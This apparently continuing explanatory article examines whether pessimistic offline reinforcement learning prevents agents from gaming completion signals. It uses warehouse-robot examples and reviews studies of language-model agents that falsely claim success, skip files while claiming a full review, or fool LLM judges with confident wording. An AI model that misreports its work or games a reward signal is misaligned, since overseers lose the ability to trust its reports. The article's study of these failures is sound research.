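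A direct test would keep the true outcomes the same and vary only how often agents stop in the log. It would compare one algorithm with its penalty, the same algorithm without it, and behaviour cloning, and record whether each episode ended because the agent chose to stop or because it reached the time limit.

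## Does pessimism stop an agent from gaming the sign that a task is done?

In the worked examples of stopping too early or too late, the log's averages were exactly right. Real logs of finished tasks can be less reliable, because the final reward depends on a completion signal that can be wrong, such as the agent's own report or a sensor reading. A pessimistic penalty shrinks as examples accumulate, whether or not their labels are true, so if a log holds thousands of false successes of the same kind, a pessimistic agent will treat them as real.

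### A false "done" with plenty of records

Suppose the warehouse gives its robot a reward of 1 whenever the computer system accepts a "delivered" message. The robot can send the message as soon as it nears the dock, or it can continue the delivery for five more steps and then send it. The system accepts 95% of messages in both cases, but only 40% of the early ones are true. As before, the penalty for each step is 1/√n, where n is the number of records.

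| Plan | Records | Reward in the log | Total penalty | Pessimistic value | True success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Delivered" at once | 400 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| "Delivered" at once | 10,000 | 0.95 | 0.01 | **0.94** | 0.40 |
| Five more steps, then "delivered" | 400 for each of the six steps | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.65 | **0.95** |

With no penalty, the plans would tie at 0.95. Pessimism favours the plan with the false message because it is shorter and so has fewer uncertain steps. More records of the false message only raise that plan's score. Even with 10,000 records of each honest step, the longer plan scores 0.89, below the 0.90 that the false message gets from 400 records.

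The penalty works as intended. It accounts for the difference between the average of 400 records and the average of infinitely many records *of the same kind*, but further records would be mislabeled in the same way. If the labels were true, the early message would score 0.40 − 0.05 = 0.35 and the robot would do the work. An ensemble of reward models has the same weakness when all its members learn the same mistake.

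### A trick nobody has recorded

Pessimism does help against ways of gaming the signal that never appear in the data. Suppose the system also accepts a delivery when a scale under the dock registers enough weight, and the robot could trigger the scale by parking on it. No robot has ever done this. An agent without a penalty may try it if its network overrates the action. Under the rule of Rashidinejad and colleagues, an action with no records gets a lower bound of −1, so a pessimistic robot makes a real delivery instead.

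This protection lasts only while the trick is rare in the log. If parking on the scale also earns 0.95 on average, it scores below the honest plan's 0.65 when the log has 11 or fewer records of it. With 12 records, it scores 0.66. A company that lets its robots explore, or that adds each month's runs to the next training log, could easily collect that many.

The protection also depends on how the algorithm measures unfamiliarity. "Delivered" may be the most common final action in the log. A method that judges familiarity by similar features could therefore treat a false "delivered" in a new situation as familiar, because it resembles thousands of true ones.

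### Why more data does not wash out false labels

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, study logs in which an adversary has altered a share ε of the records. They prove that no algorithm can avoid some loss in the worst case, even if the adversary changes only the rewards. This loss is proportional to the product of ε, the number of steps in the task and the number of features that describe states and actions.

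The number of features matters because the adversary can concentrate its changes on one action. If a log covers 20 combinations of state and action equally, falsifying 1% of all its records can falsify 20% of the records for one combination. Random labelling errors would be spread more evenly, but a completion check that accepts a certain kind of false report makes the same error on the same action every time, so its errors are concentrated much like the adversary's.

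*Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (2023) presents an algorithm that does about as well as it would on clean data if the total corruption is no more than roughly √n, where n is the number of records. Ignoring constant factors, and counting each false label as one unit of corruption, this allows about 100 false labels in 10,000 records but only about 1,000 in a million. The tolerable share falls from 1% to 0.1%, so a check that is wrong at a constant rate will exceed it once the dataset is large enough.

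A designer can add a penalty for possible corruption that does not shrink with more data, as Zhang and colleagues do. Their method needs an upper limit on ε, and they prove that every algorithm needs one when the log covers only some of the options. Suppose early messages make up 10% of a log and always earn the reward, while honest work makes up the rest and earns it half the time. The early message may be the best choice, or, if 10% of the labels could be false, it may never succeed. Both cases produce the same log, so an algorithm that learns the best policy from clean data has to choose the early message in both.

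Even knowing the rate of false labels may not be enough. In the table's example, a designer who suspects that up to 60% of early messages earned false credit could subtract a further 0.60 from the value of sending one. With 400 records, this lowers the value from 0.90 to 0.30, and the robot does the honest work. But if the designer subtracts 0.60 from every plan that ends in "delivered", the honest plan falls to 0.05, which is still below 0.30, so the robot sends the early message. The designer therefore has to know which completions are suspect, and with that knowledge could correct the labels directly.

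### How often agents claim work they have not done

Several 2026 studies compared what existing language models reported doing as agents with what they had done, and found false reports. A training log labelled by the agents' own reports might contain similar errors. The studies did not examine how any of the models estimates value, so they do not show that pessimistic values caused the false reports.

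Advani examined 9,876 runs of tau2-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, by models from eight families. Of the 1,730 failed runs, 616 ended with the agent saying it had done what the customer asked. In the airline and retail tasks, 45% to 48% of failures ended this way. Because most runs succeeded, only about 7% of all claims of success were false, assuming every successful agent also claimed success.

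In the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could also check the system's state, false successes made up only 3% of failures. An independent check may discourage false claims, but Advani warns that telecom was the only domain with one and had just 15 cases.

The rate was much higher on AppWorld, where coding agents handle email, payments and shopping. The agents record "success" or "fail" in a database when they finish, so Advani could identify false successes without interpreting what they wrote. Of 1,879 failed runs with a recorded status, 1,425 (75.8%) were recorded as "success". This figure covers only two of the four agent designs, because the other two always recorded "success" when they finished. The models were also old by 2026 standards, with GPT-4o among the newest.

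Embodied agents, which act through a body in a physical or simulated world, also falsely report success. Chen and colleagues gave 20 models 1,000 simulated household tasks without telling them whether their actions had worked. Among the ten models they analysed most closely, 65% to 88% of false reports of success came when the agent had neither moved closer to its target nor changed anything relevant. The test can't show whether the agent misjudged its progress or reported success as a default way to exit. In a log that rewards reports of success, these would be the shortest runs counted as successful, so they would have the fewest penalties.

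Better information about their actions did not reliably help the agents. Chen and colleagues repeated the tasks but told the agents when something blocked their path or an object was out of reach. With this feedback, the share of episodes in which Claude Sonnet 4 made false reports fell by 23 percentage points, from 70%. But its rate of verified success rose by only 0.9 points, while the share of episodes in which it ran out of steps without reporting rose by 8.5 points.

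*BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) tested 14 models on 47 simulated cases in which an agent helps a patient deal with insurers, clinics and suppliers. Of 1,974 runs, 1,053 did not achieve everything the case required. In 744 of these, the agent called "finish" with required work still undone, while only 219 reached the limit of 150 actions. Almost all the agents that finished early had done some of the work.

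An agent can call "finish" to hand over a case and list what remains, so the call is not necessarily a false claim of completion. Vasudevan and colleagues therefore had reviewers read the final summaries without seeing the results. The reviewers agreed only moderately, but they identified 717 clear claims of completion, of which 233 were false.

In *CodeActionBench* (Lyu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), models wrote programs to control two simulated robot arms in 25 tasks, such as stacking blocks and hanging up a mug. A hidden program checked the result, and the agent separately stated whether it thought it had succeeded. GPT-6 Astra claimed success in 3 of its 20 failed attempts. Claude Opus 5 did so in 13 of 38 failed attempts with the benchmark's standard software and in 11 of 41 with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool.

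For a training log, the share of *success claims* that are false is the more useful figure, because it is the fraction of "successes" that would be mislabeled.

| Study and agent | Claims of success | False | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vasudevan and colleagues, 14 models | 717 | 233 | 32% |
| Lyu and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra | 57 | 3 | 5% |
| Lyu and colleagues, Claude Opus 5, standard software | 49 | 13 | 27% |
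| Lyu and colleagues, Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 41 | 11 | 27% |

False claims can also hide mistakes in the work. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to review collections of files. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file completely unread. It claimed a full review in 52.8% of those incomplete runs and did not mention the gap in another 27.5%. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58% of the defects planted in the files, compared with 32% for agents that opened every file. The researchers designed these tasks to be demanding, so the rates should not be taken as typical.

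Smyth and colleagues suggest that training may be partly responsible, though they did not test this explanation. Graders who see only a final report may give a lower score to one that admits a gap than to one that claims the work is complete. Claiming to have finished a hard task also takes far less effort than finishing it.

### Why another language model may miss it

Developers often ask a second language model to judge whether an agent succeeded. Advani tested five such judges on tau2-bench and measured how often each rated a random false success as more suspicious than a random true one. Guessing would give 50%, and no judge exceeded 65% with any prompt tested, even when given the full task specification.

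The judges relied on confident language, giving much higher completion scores to runs with phrases such as "successfully processed", whatever the outcome. When they compared an agent that falsely claimed success with one that admitted failure, they usually found the honest agent more suspicious. A developer who used their scores as rewards would therefore reward agents for making false claims. On AppWorld, where the judges saw only a list of the agent's operations, they seemed to take long, complicated sequences as a sign of success, and the best judge reached 54%. The judges included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so newer models may do better.

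Simple statistical classifiers worked better, scoring 83% on tau2-bench and 95% on AppWorld on tasks absent from their training data. When Advani had a classifier flag the most suspicious 10% of tau2-bench runs, it caught 72% of the false successes, while the best judge caught 13%. But half of the classifier's flags were false alarms, and it did much worse when trained on airline tasks and tested on retail ones, or the reverse. The classifier is useful for choosing which runs a person should inspect, but it would be a risky source of reward because an agent could learn to change its wording instead of doing the work.

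### Labels from the state of the world

The most direct remedy is to take the label from the environment, by checking whether the parcel is on the dock or the refund is in the database. *Terminal-World* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this for 5,723 training tasks for agents that work through a computer's command line. After each run, a program tests the final state of the files and software and labels the run a success or a failure. The researchers keep both kinds of run. They also require every test to fail before the agent starts, which excludes tests that an agent could pass by doing nothing.

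A correct label for the final state can still miss harm along the way. In the patient cases, Vasudevan and colleagues found that 254 of the 921 runs that achieved every required outcome also broke a rule, most often by acting without the necessary permission. They caught these violations by checking each action as the agent took it. In a log that recorded only outcomes, all 921 runs would count as successes, and a pessimistic agent would learn to repeat the violations if they were common enough.

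Some tasks also have no state that shows whether they are done. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) describes a program that blocks an agent's actions when they conflict with a record of the task's state. Blocking helps when failures are common and the record is enough to identify them. It can do harm when the decision requires judgement, and it stops correct actions when the record is wrong.

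### Scoring the work and the report separately

Like Chen and colleagues, *MCAIR* (2026) judges an agent's work and its final report separately. An agent counts as unfaithful if its report claims more than the record of its actions supports. An agent that fails and reports the failure counts as faithful.

This distinction matters for rewards. The table compares a reward for claiming success, a reward for success that the agent also reports correctly, and an invented scheme that gives 1 for finished work plus 0.5 for an accurate report.

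| Outcome | Reward for the claim | Reward for verified success | Work and report scored separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished, says so | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Finished, says it failed | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Failed, admits it | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Failed, claims success | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Rewarding verified success removes the reward for false claims but gives the agent no reason to admit failure. If there is a 10% chance that it has finished, claiming success earns 0.1 on average and admitting failure earns nothing. Under the scheme that rewards accurate reports separately, claiming success earns 0.15 and admitting failure earns 0.55. Claiming success earns more only when the agent is more likely than not to have finished. A larger reward for accurate reports would not change this threshold, but a penalty for false claims would raise it. If each false claim of success reduced the agent's reward by 0.5, claiming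 success would earn more only when the chance of having finished was above two thirds.

Rewarding an agent for honesty in a few special cases may not be enough to make it honest in others. According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI trained its o3 model on impossible tasks and rewarded it for admitting failure, which reduced its false claims. The later GPT-5.6 models were still misleading in 93.6% of their incomplete file reviews. Smyth and colleagues recommend comparing an agent's report with the full record of what it did.

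### Replacing real outcomes with predicted ones

Checking real outcomes can be slow and expensive, so developers may prefer to predict them. *Before the Rollout Ends* describes a method called Contextual Early Reward, which stops each training attempt at a coding task after 40 steps. A language model then scores the unfinished attempt against a weighted checklist for that task, which might include whether the agent found the relevant code and tested its changes. This score replaces real test results as the reward.

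A 9-billion-parameter model trained this way solved 51.6% of new tasks, compared with 49.7% for one trained on complete attempts with real test results, and its training used 52.7% fewer tokens. The token saving is substantial, but the difference in accuracy is small, and the reported error margins do not include variation between training runs.

Yet during training, the predicted scores and the real tests agreed on which of two attempts was better only 60.9% of the time, compared with about 73% in an earlier check on past attempts. The checklists came from those past attempts, and the agent's behaviour changed as it trained. Some disagreement may be harmless, because a sensible attempt can still fail later for unforeseeable reasons. *Before the Rollout Ends* concludes that the two kinds of reward are not interchangeable and suggests combining them.

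A pessimistic agent may treat 10,000 predicted successes as 10,000 observed ones. If the predictor always overrates attempts that run many tests and end with a confident summary, the penalty on that behaviour will shrink to almost nothing as predictions accumulate, while the error stays the same size. A designer can reduce this risk by checking a random sample of real outcomes and counting only those in n.

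In the warehouse, suppose somebody inspects the dock after 100 randomly chosen early messages and 100 honest finishes, and finds the parcel there after 40 of the early messages and 95 of the honest finishes. The early message then scores 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.30, and the honest plan scores 0.95 − 0.25 − 0.10 = 0.60. The 0.25 comes from the honest plan's five working steps, which still have 400 records each, since the inspections affect only the final success rate. With the same success rates but only 25 inspections of each, the scores would be 0.20 for the early message and 0.50 for the honest plan. A few dozen true labels can therefore correct the agent's preference for the early message, while 10,000 unchecked labels would strengthen it.

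## When does pessimism cost more than it protects?

Correcting the labels in a log helps only with actions that the log contains. If the best action is missing, a pessimistic agent will avoid it, and its designer may never learn what the agent passed up.

### An option the log never tried

Ni and colleagues demonstrate this harm with a choice between two slot machines, or "arms". Each pull pays 1 or 0, and an agent gets 100 pulls. The familiar arm pays out half the time, and the log contains only pulls of that arm.

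A group of models trained to predict rewards in a two-armed bandit made similar predictions for the familiar arm, but their predictions for the unseen arm varied about ten times as much. An agent that subtracts a large enough multiple of this variation from each arm's predicted reward always pulls the familiar arm, whether the unseen arm gives a reward 10% or 90% of the time. Since it never tries the unseen arm, it never gets the evidence that would shrink the penalty.

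The paper's alternative is a Bayesian agent, which treats each model as a possible world and aims for the highest average reward across all of them. It remembers the results of its own pulls, so it can try the unseen arm for a while and then settle on the better one. In the paper's tests, it did slightly worse than the pessimistic agent when the unseen arm was worse, and much better when the unseen arm was better.

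A rough calculation supports trying the unseen arm. Suppose an agent considers every payout rate for that arm equally likely, pulls it ten times, and then sticks with whichever arm looks better. Over 100 pulls it earns about 60 on average, against 50 for the pessimistic agent. If the unseen arm never pays, the agent gives up only 5 by trying it.

### What if the trial does lasting harm?

That calculation assumes the agent can go back to the familiar arm after a bad result. Suppose instead that the unseen arm might break the machine on the first pull and leave the agent with nothing. An agent that maximises average reward would still try it if the chance of breakage were below about 17%, because 83% of 60 is about 50. A sufficiently pessimistic agent would never try it, however small the chance of breakage.

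If the breakage could also injure somebody, the Bayesian agent would account for this only if its reward and models included injuries. With a 1% chance of breakage and injury, the designer would have to set the injury penalty at around 960 winning pulls before the agent avoided the arm. The designer can't get either number from the log, because nobody has ever pulled that arm. Training models only on the familiar arm's payouts gives them no basis for predicting that the other arm is dangerous.

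The pessimistic agent is therefore safer when a mistake can't be undone and the familiar option is tolerable, but not when the familiar option itself does the harm. If the familiar option were a treatment that doesn't work for half of patients, never trying the alternative could also lead to deaths. Ni and colleagues recommend their approach where an agent can adapt as it goes, and suggest restoring the penalty in safety-critical settings.

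### Planning for the average world

The NEUBAY algorithm applies the Bayesian idea to simulated robots. It trains 100 models of the environment on the log. Each imagined run starts from a recorded moment and uses one randomly chosen model throughout, as though that model were the real world. The agent remembers the whole run, so it can learn to work out which world it is in and adjust its behavior.

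Without a penalty, the agent may again overestimate values. NEUBAY limits this by imagining long runs. For a run of H steps, the learning target is

the discounted sum of the H imagined rewards + γ^H × the estimated value of what follows.

With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, 95% of an error in the value estimated at the end of a simulated run passes into the training target if the run lasts 5 steps, but only 13% if it lasts 200. Longer runs also give the models' own errors more time to build up, so NEUBAY cuts a run when the models disagree more than they do anywhere in the logged data. MOReL penalises the agent for crossing a similar boundary, whereas NEUBAY treats the cut as a truncation, without a penalty.

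The long runs were essential. When Ni and colleagues cut runs short at a stricter threshold, one that 10% of the logged steps exceeded, the average score on 12 walking and running datasets fell from 80.1 to 22.5.

They tested NEUBAY on 33 datasets and counted how often it was among the best methods.

| Data | Datasets | NEUBAY among the best |
|---|---|---|
| Low quality | 11 | 5 |
| Medium quality, moderate coverage | 7 | 5 |
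| Medium quality, narrow coverage | 15 | 3 |

NEUBAY set a new best average score on seven datasets, though only three of the gains were statistically significant. The strongest conservative method had a higher average than NEUBAY in all four groups of tasks. The difference was small for the 12 walking and running datasets (83.6 against NEUBAY's 80.1) and large for mazes (64.9 against 28.8).

Adding a penalty to NEUBAY had mixed effects. On the medium hopper data, it raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8. In the mazes where NEUBAY had some success, every penalty tested cut the average score from 43.2 to 12 or less. Heavy penalties made performance much worse on six of eight low-quality datasets, as the slot-machine example would suggest. But on another low-quality dataset, hopper data from random actions, a penalty raised the score from 24.5 to 48.2. The quality of the data is therefore only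 a rough guide to whether pessimism will help. These results also come from simulations, where a robot that falls over only loses points.

### Uneven penalties

The harm pessimism does also depends on which values it lowers. Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2026), in *Generalization in offline RL*, argue that for an agent facing new situations, the structure of pessimism matters more than the amount.

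In one example, a robot arm with two joints is mounted somewhere on a circle, and its hand has to reach the centre. The agent trains with the arm at four points a quarter turn apart and then has to work at other points. Rotating the whole scene doesn't change the task, so the correct values don't change either.

They lowered the values at four training points, either in the same way at all four or in ways that broke the symmetry, then trained a neural network to reproduce them. Both sets of lowered values still ranked a correct action highest at every training point. The table gives the average score at new points, where the best possible score is about 1.

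| Largest amount subtracted | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same at every point | 0.76 | 0.92 | **0.99** | **0.99** |
| Symmetry broken | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.23 |

The agent with even pessimism could undervalue actions by ten times the highest possible reward and still act almost perfectly, while the agent with uneven pessimism got worse as the penalties grew. In the last column, the uneven version also scored only 0.51 at the training points, so failure to generalise doesn't fully explain its score of 0.23.

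Weltevrede and colleagues prove a similar result for infinitely wide networks. If the pessimism is symmetric, then no matter how strong it is, the agent will still act optimally in new situations with high probability. They also prove that in some tasks a mild asymmetric penalty does worse than an extreme symmetric one.

The theorem on symmetric pessimism requires the correct action to still beat every wrong one by a large enough margin. Pessimism often violates this condition. A penalty that lowers every corridor's value equally doesn't change which corridor is best, but it can make stopping look better than all of them. Penalties based on logged data are also rarely uniform. If a warehouse has two identical wings and the robot has worked mostly in one, the same route will have a larger penalty in the other.

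A designer who knows about such a symmetry can build it into training. Weltevrede and colleagues did this with IQL, using recordings from only one arm position:

| Training | Expert data | Poor data |
|---|---|---|
| Recordings alone | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| With rotated copies added | 0.94 | 0.61 |
| With an extra cost for acting differently on rotated copies | **0.98** | **0.85** |

CQL gave similar results. The experiment covers one simple task whose symmetry was known in advance, and IQL barely lowers its value estimates when evidence is lacking. The results therefore support building in symmetry more strongly than they support the claim about pessimism.

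### A low failure rate that a trivial policy can match

An agent that rarely fails may have stopped using its most useful option. *SeqRoute* (Xu, Zheng and Wang, 2026) used CQL to decide which of two language models should answer each message in a conversation of up to four turns. The strong model costs ten times as much per token as the weak one, and each conversation has a fixed budget. The agent earns a quality score between 0 and 1 for each answer and loses 5 if the budget runs out.

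| Policy | Average cost | Ran out of budget | Use of strong model | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always weak | 914 | 0.1% | 0% | **−2.94** |
| Simple budget rule | 3,837 | 0.1% | 57.4% | **−2.94** |
| CQL with added cost penalty | 921 | 0.3% | 0.1% | −2.95 |
| CQL | 3,275 | 24.3% | 39.3% | −3.44 |
| Behaviour cloning | 3,482 | 31.8% | 47.6% | −3.65 |
| Always strong | 5,146 | 70.9% | 100% | −4.16 |

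CQL alone was modestly better than behaviour cloning at staying within budget. The 0.3% figure required another step, in which the program subtracts λ times each model's estimated cost when choosing between them. The weak model costs 188 and the strong one 2,000, so with λ = 0.0005 the strong model's penalty is 0.91 larger. Since a single answer can earn at most 1, the agent almost never chooses the strong model. A program that always picks the weak model is slightly cheaper, runs out of budget less often and needs no training.

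Always choosing the weak model also ties for the best return with a rule that picks the strong model whenever the remaining budget per turn covers it. The tie doesn't show that the weak model's answers are as good, because Xu and colleagues took the quality scores from the logged conversations, and the return mostly follows how often the budget runs out, falling by about 0.2 for every ten-percentage-point increase. The returns are also hard to reconcile with the stated reward, which should give a positive return to a policy that almost never runs out of budget. Leaving aside the penalty for running out, CQL scored 0.17 points lower on quality than behaviour cloning.

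Xu and colleagues attribute CQL's low spending to its pessimism. They argue that the log rarely shows the strong model being chosen when little budget remains, so CQL lowers the value of choosing it in those states. But they made the log by having both models answer at every turn, and each model accounts for exactly half of the recorded choices. They then replayed the same choices under five imaginary budgets, so choices of the strong model should be common in low-budget states too.

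A simpler explanation is that CQL learns from the 5-point loss, while behaviour cloning ignores rewards. Training the same agent without CQL's extra term would help separate these explanations, but the study did not do this. The imaginary budgets did not clearly help either. In the setting shown in the table, CQL ran out of budget in 18.5% of sessions when trained without them and 24.3% when trained with them.

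### Robots that freeze in crowds

Engineers have long dealt with excessive caution in robots that move among people. *Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) describes the "freezing robot" problem. In a dense enough crowd, the robot's planner classifies every path forward as unsafe, so the robot stops or makes needless detours, even though a safe path usually exists.

One cause of excessive caution is that predictions become less certain further into the future. Suppose a robot allows for an error of 0.3 metres per second in each pedestrian's speed. After one second, a person could be 0.3 metres to either side of the predicted position, and after five seconds, 1.5 metres. The robot would then see no gap between two people walking three metres apart.

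Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, shows that a robot can freeze even if it knows exactly where each person would walk if the robot weren't there. People walking shoulder to shoulder leave no gap, but they will often make room for someone coming the other way. A planner that predicts each person separately doesn't account for this.

The cautious robot was also less safe. Trautman ran 488 trials in a university dining hall and found that a planner without a model of cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often as the best planner with one. In one run, a robot steering to avoid people hit a wall.

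*Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) likewise attributes freezing to overly conservative predictions that together block every path, and argues that perfect predictions of individuals would not be enough to prevent it. In *Frozone* (2020), Sathyamoorthy, Patel and colleagues have the robot predict where pedestrians could trap it and steer around that area early, which reduced freezing by more than 80% in difficult scenes.

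These planners are cautious about how people will move, which is different from lowering a learned value because a log has few examples. But they show a limit of Cohen's reply that a mentor's evidence would keep a pessimistic agent from being paralysed. More evidence about how individuals walk would not get this robot moving, because its model leaves out how people respond to the robot.

### Values too low to learn from

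An agent that keeps learning after deployment should be able to correct excessive pessimism, but *Cal-QL* (Nakamoto, Zhai and colleagues, 2023) found that the correction can make the agent perform worse for a time.

Suppose the warehouse robot's usual corridor delivers 70% of parcels, but CQL has given it a value of only 0.20. The robot starts learning online and tries a poor route that works 40% of the time. Its estimate for that route rises to 0.40, twice the corridor's value, so the robot switches. It may need many more trips before the corridor's value recovers. Nakamoto and colleagues call this "unlearning", and they saw CQL's performance recover as its values rose to a realistic level.

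Their method, Cal-QL, puts a floor under the pessimism. CQL pushes down the values of actions the agent favours, and Cal-QL stops pushing once a value falls below that of a reference policy, usually the behaviour in the log. In CQL's extra term, it replaces Q(s, a) for the agent's own actions with

the larger of Q(s, a) and V_ref(s).

If 60% of logged trips from the junction succeed, training stops lowering the corridor's value at about 0.60, so a route that works 40% of the time no longer looks better than the corridor.

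The table gives scores before and after online learning. In the pen task, a simulated robot hand has to turn a pen to a given position.

| Method | Average of 11 tasks | Pen task |
|---|---|---|
| CQL | 42 → 71 | 55 → 13 |
| CQL, with its penalty removed online | 42 → 29 | 48 → 10 |
| IQL | 50 → 69 | 88 → 92 |
| Cal-QL | 44 → **90** | 79 → **99** |

CQL usually improved in the end, but in the pen task it lost most of what it had learned. Switching off the penalty when online learning began was worse on average than keeping it.

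The problem was worst when the data were narrow. Nakamoto and colleagues trained agents on a maze using recordings of one scripted route between a fixed start and a fixed goal. CQL's performance dropped when online learning began and never recovered. With varied recordings, CQL and Cal-QL did about equally well. Designers also have the most reason to want pessimism when data are narrow. But Cal-QL's floor depends on the returns in the log, so false reports of success would set it too high.

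How much pessimism is useful may also depend on how long the agent can keep learning. Ni and colleagues cite a 2025 analysis by Sentenac and colleagues, which found that optimism could be better during online learning in slot-machine problems, depending on the number of trials available.

### Setting the penalty without trial runs

Researchers often choose a penalty's strength by trying several in the real task and reporting the best result. Ni and colleagues tuned NEUBAY's settings this way and note that this is common for offline benchmarks. A hospital or bus company that turned to offline RL to avoid risky trials cannot tune a penalty this way.

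One option is to train many policies and pick the one with the highest estimated value. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) ranks policies this way for a system that decides how long buses wait at stops. Four of the policies kept buses more evenly spaced than a policy that had learned online.

Choosing the strength of pessimism by predicted reward is risky, because a weaker penalty raises the prediction whether or not the policy is better. In Kidambi and colleagues' hopping experiment, this method would have turned pessimism off, although most of the boundaries they tried gave better real results than no pessimism.

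*Towards an Adaptive Social Game-Playing Robot* (2025) instead judges each training run at the point where its estimated value is closest to the logged returns. This can expose a severe overestimate. But a policy better than the one that produced the log should have a higher value, so the check favours policies that perform about as well as the logged one.

A designer could also use a separate algorithm to estimate how well each policy would do. Jiang and Xie point out that this algorithm has its own settings, which nobody can tune without trials either. This problem remains even when the log has good coverage.

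*Dynamics Models for Offline Hyperparameter Selection in Real-World RL* (2026) describes a way to choose settings for agents that will later learn online. The designer tests each setting in a model of the environment learned from logged steps. This method has a weakness when used to choose a penalty, because the model is least reliable where there is little logged data, which is also where the penalty matters most.

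A designer who can run a few real trials has to divide them between comparing policies and improving one. *Active Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that deciding the split as results come in works better than committing to one policy or giving every policy an equal share.

A designer who can't run any trials can choose an acceptable chance of error and derive the penalty from it, but the result can easily be too pessimistic. In *Semi-pessimistic Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) explain that a method which penalises values in every round of training needs all of its lower bounds to hold at the same time. A standard correction divides the acceptable chance of error among the rounds. With 100 rounds and a total chance of 5%, each bound may fail only 0.05% of the time. If estimation errors follow a bell curve, this doubles the penalty, from 1.64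 to 3.29 standard errors.

Zhu and colleagues avoid this by lowering only the estimated reward. They apply their method to a brain implant for Parkinson's disease that records neural signals every second but receives a score for the patient's movement only every two minutes. The method uses the few scores to set the penalty on the reward. It uses the plentiful recordings to predict what follows each action, and does not penalize those predictions. The recordings as a whole must cover everything that any policy might do, which is a demanding requirement for patient data.

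Even without trials, a designer can calculate how much the decision depends on the penalty. In the original three-route example, the robot takes the lift if the designer multiplies every penalty by less than about 0.43. It takes the side corridor if the multiplier is between 0.43 and 0.79, and the main corridor if it is higher. The designer cannot tell from the log which range is right, because that depends on how bad a failed trip in the lift would be.
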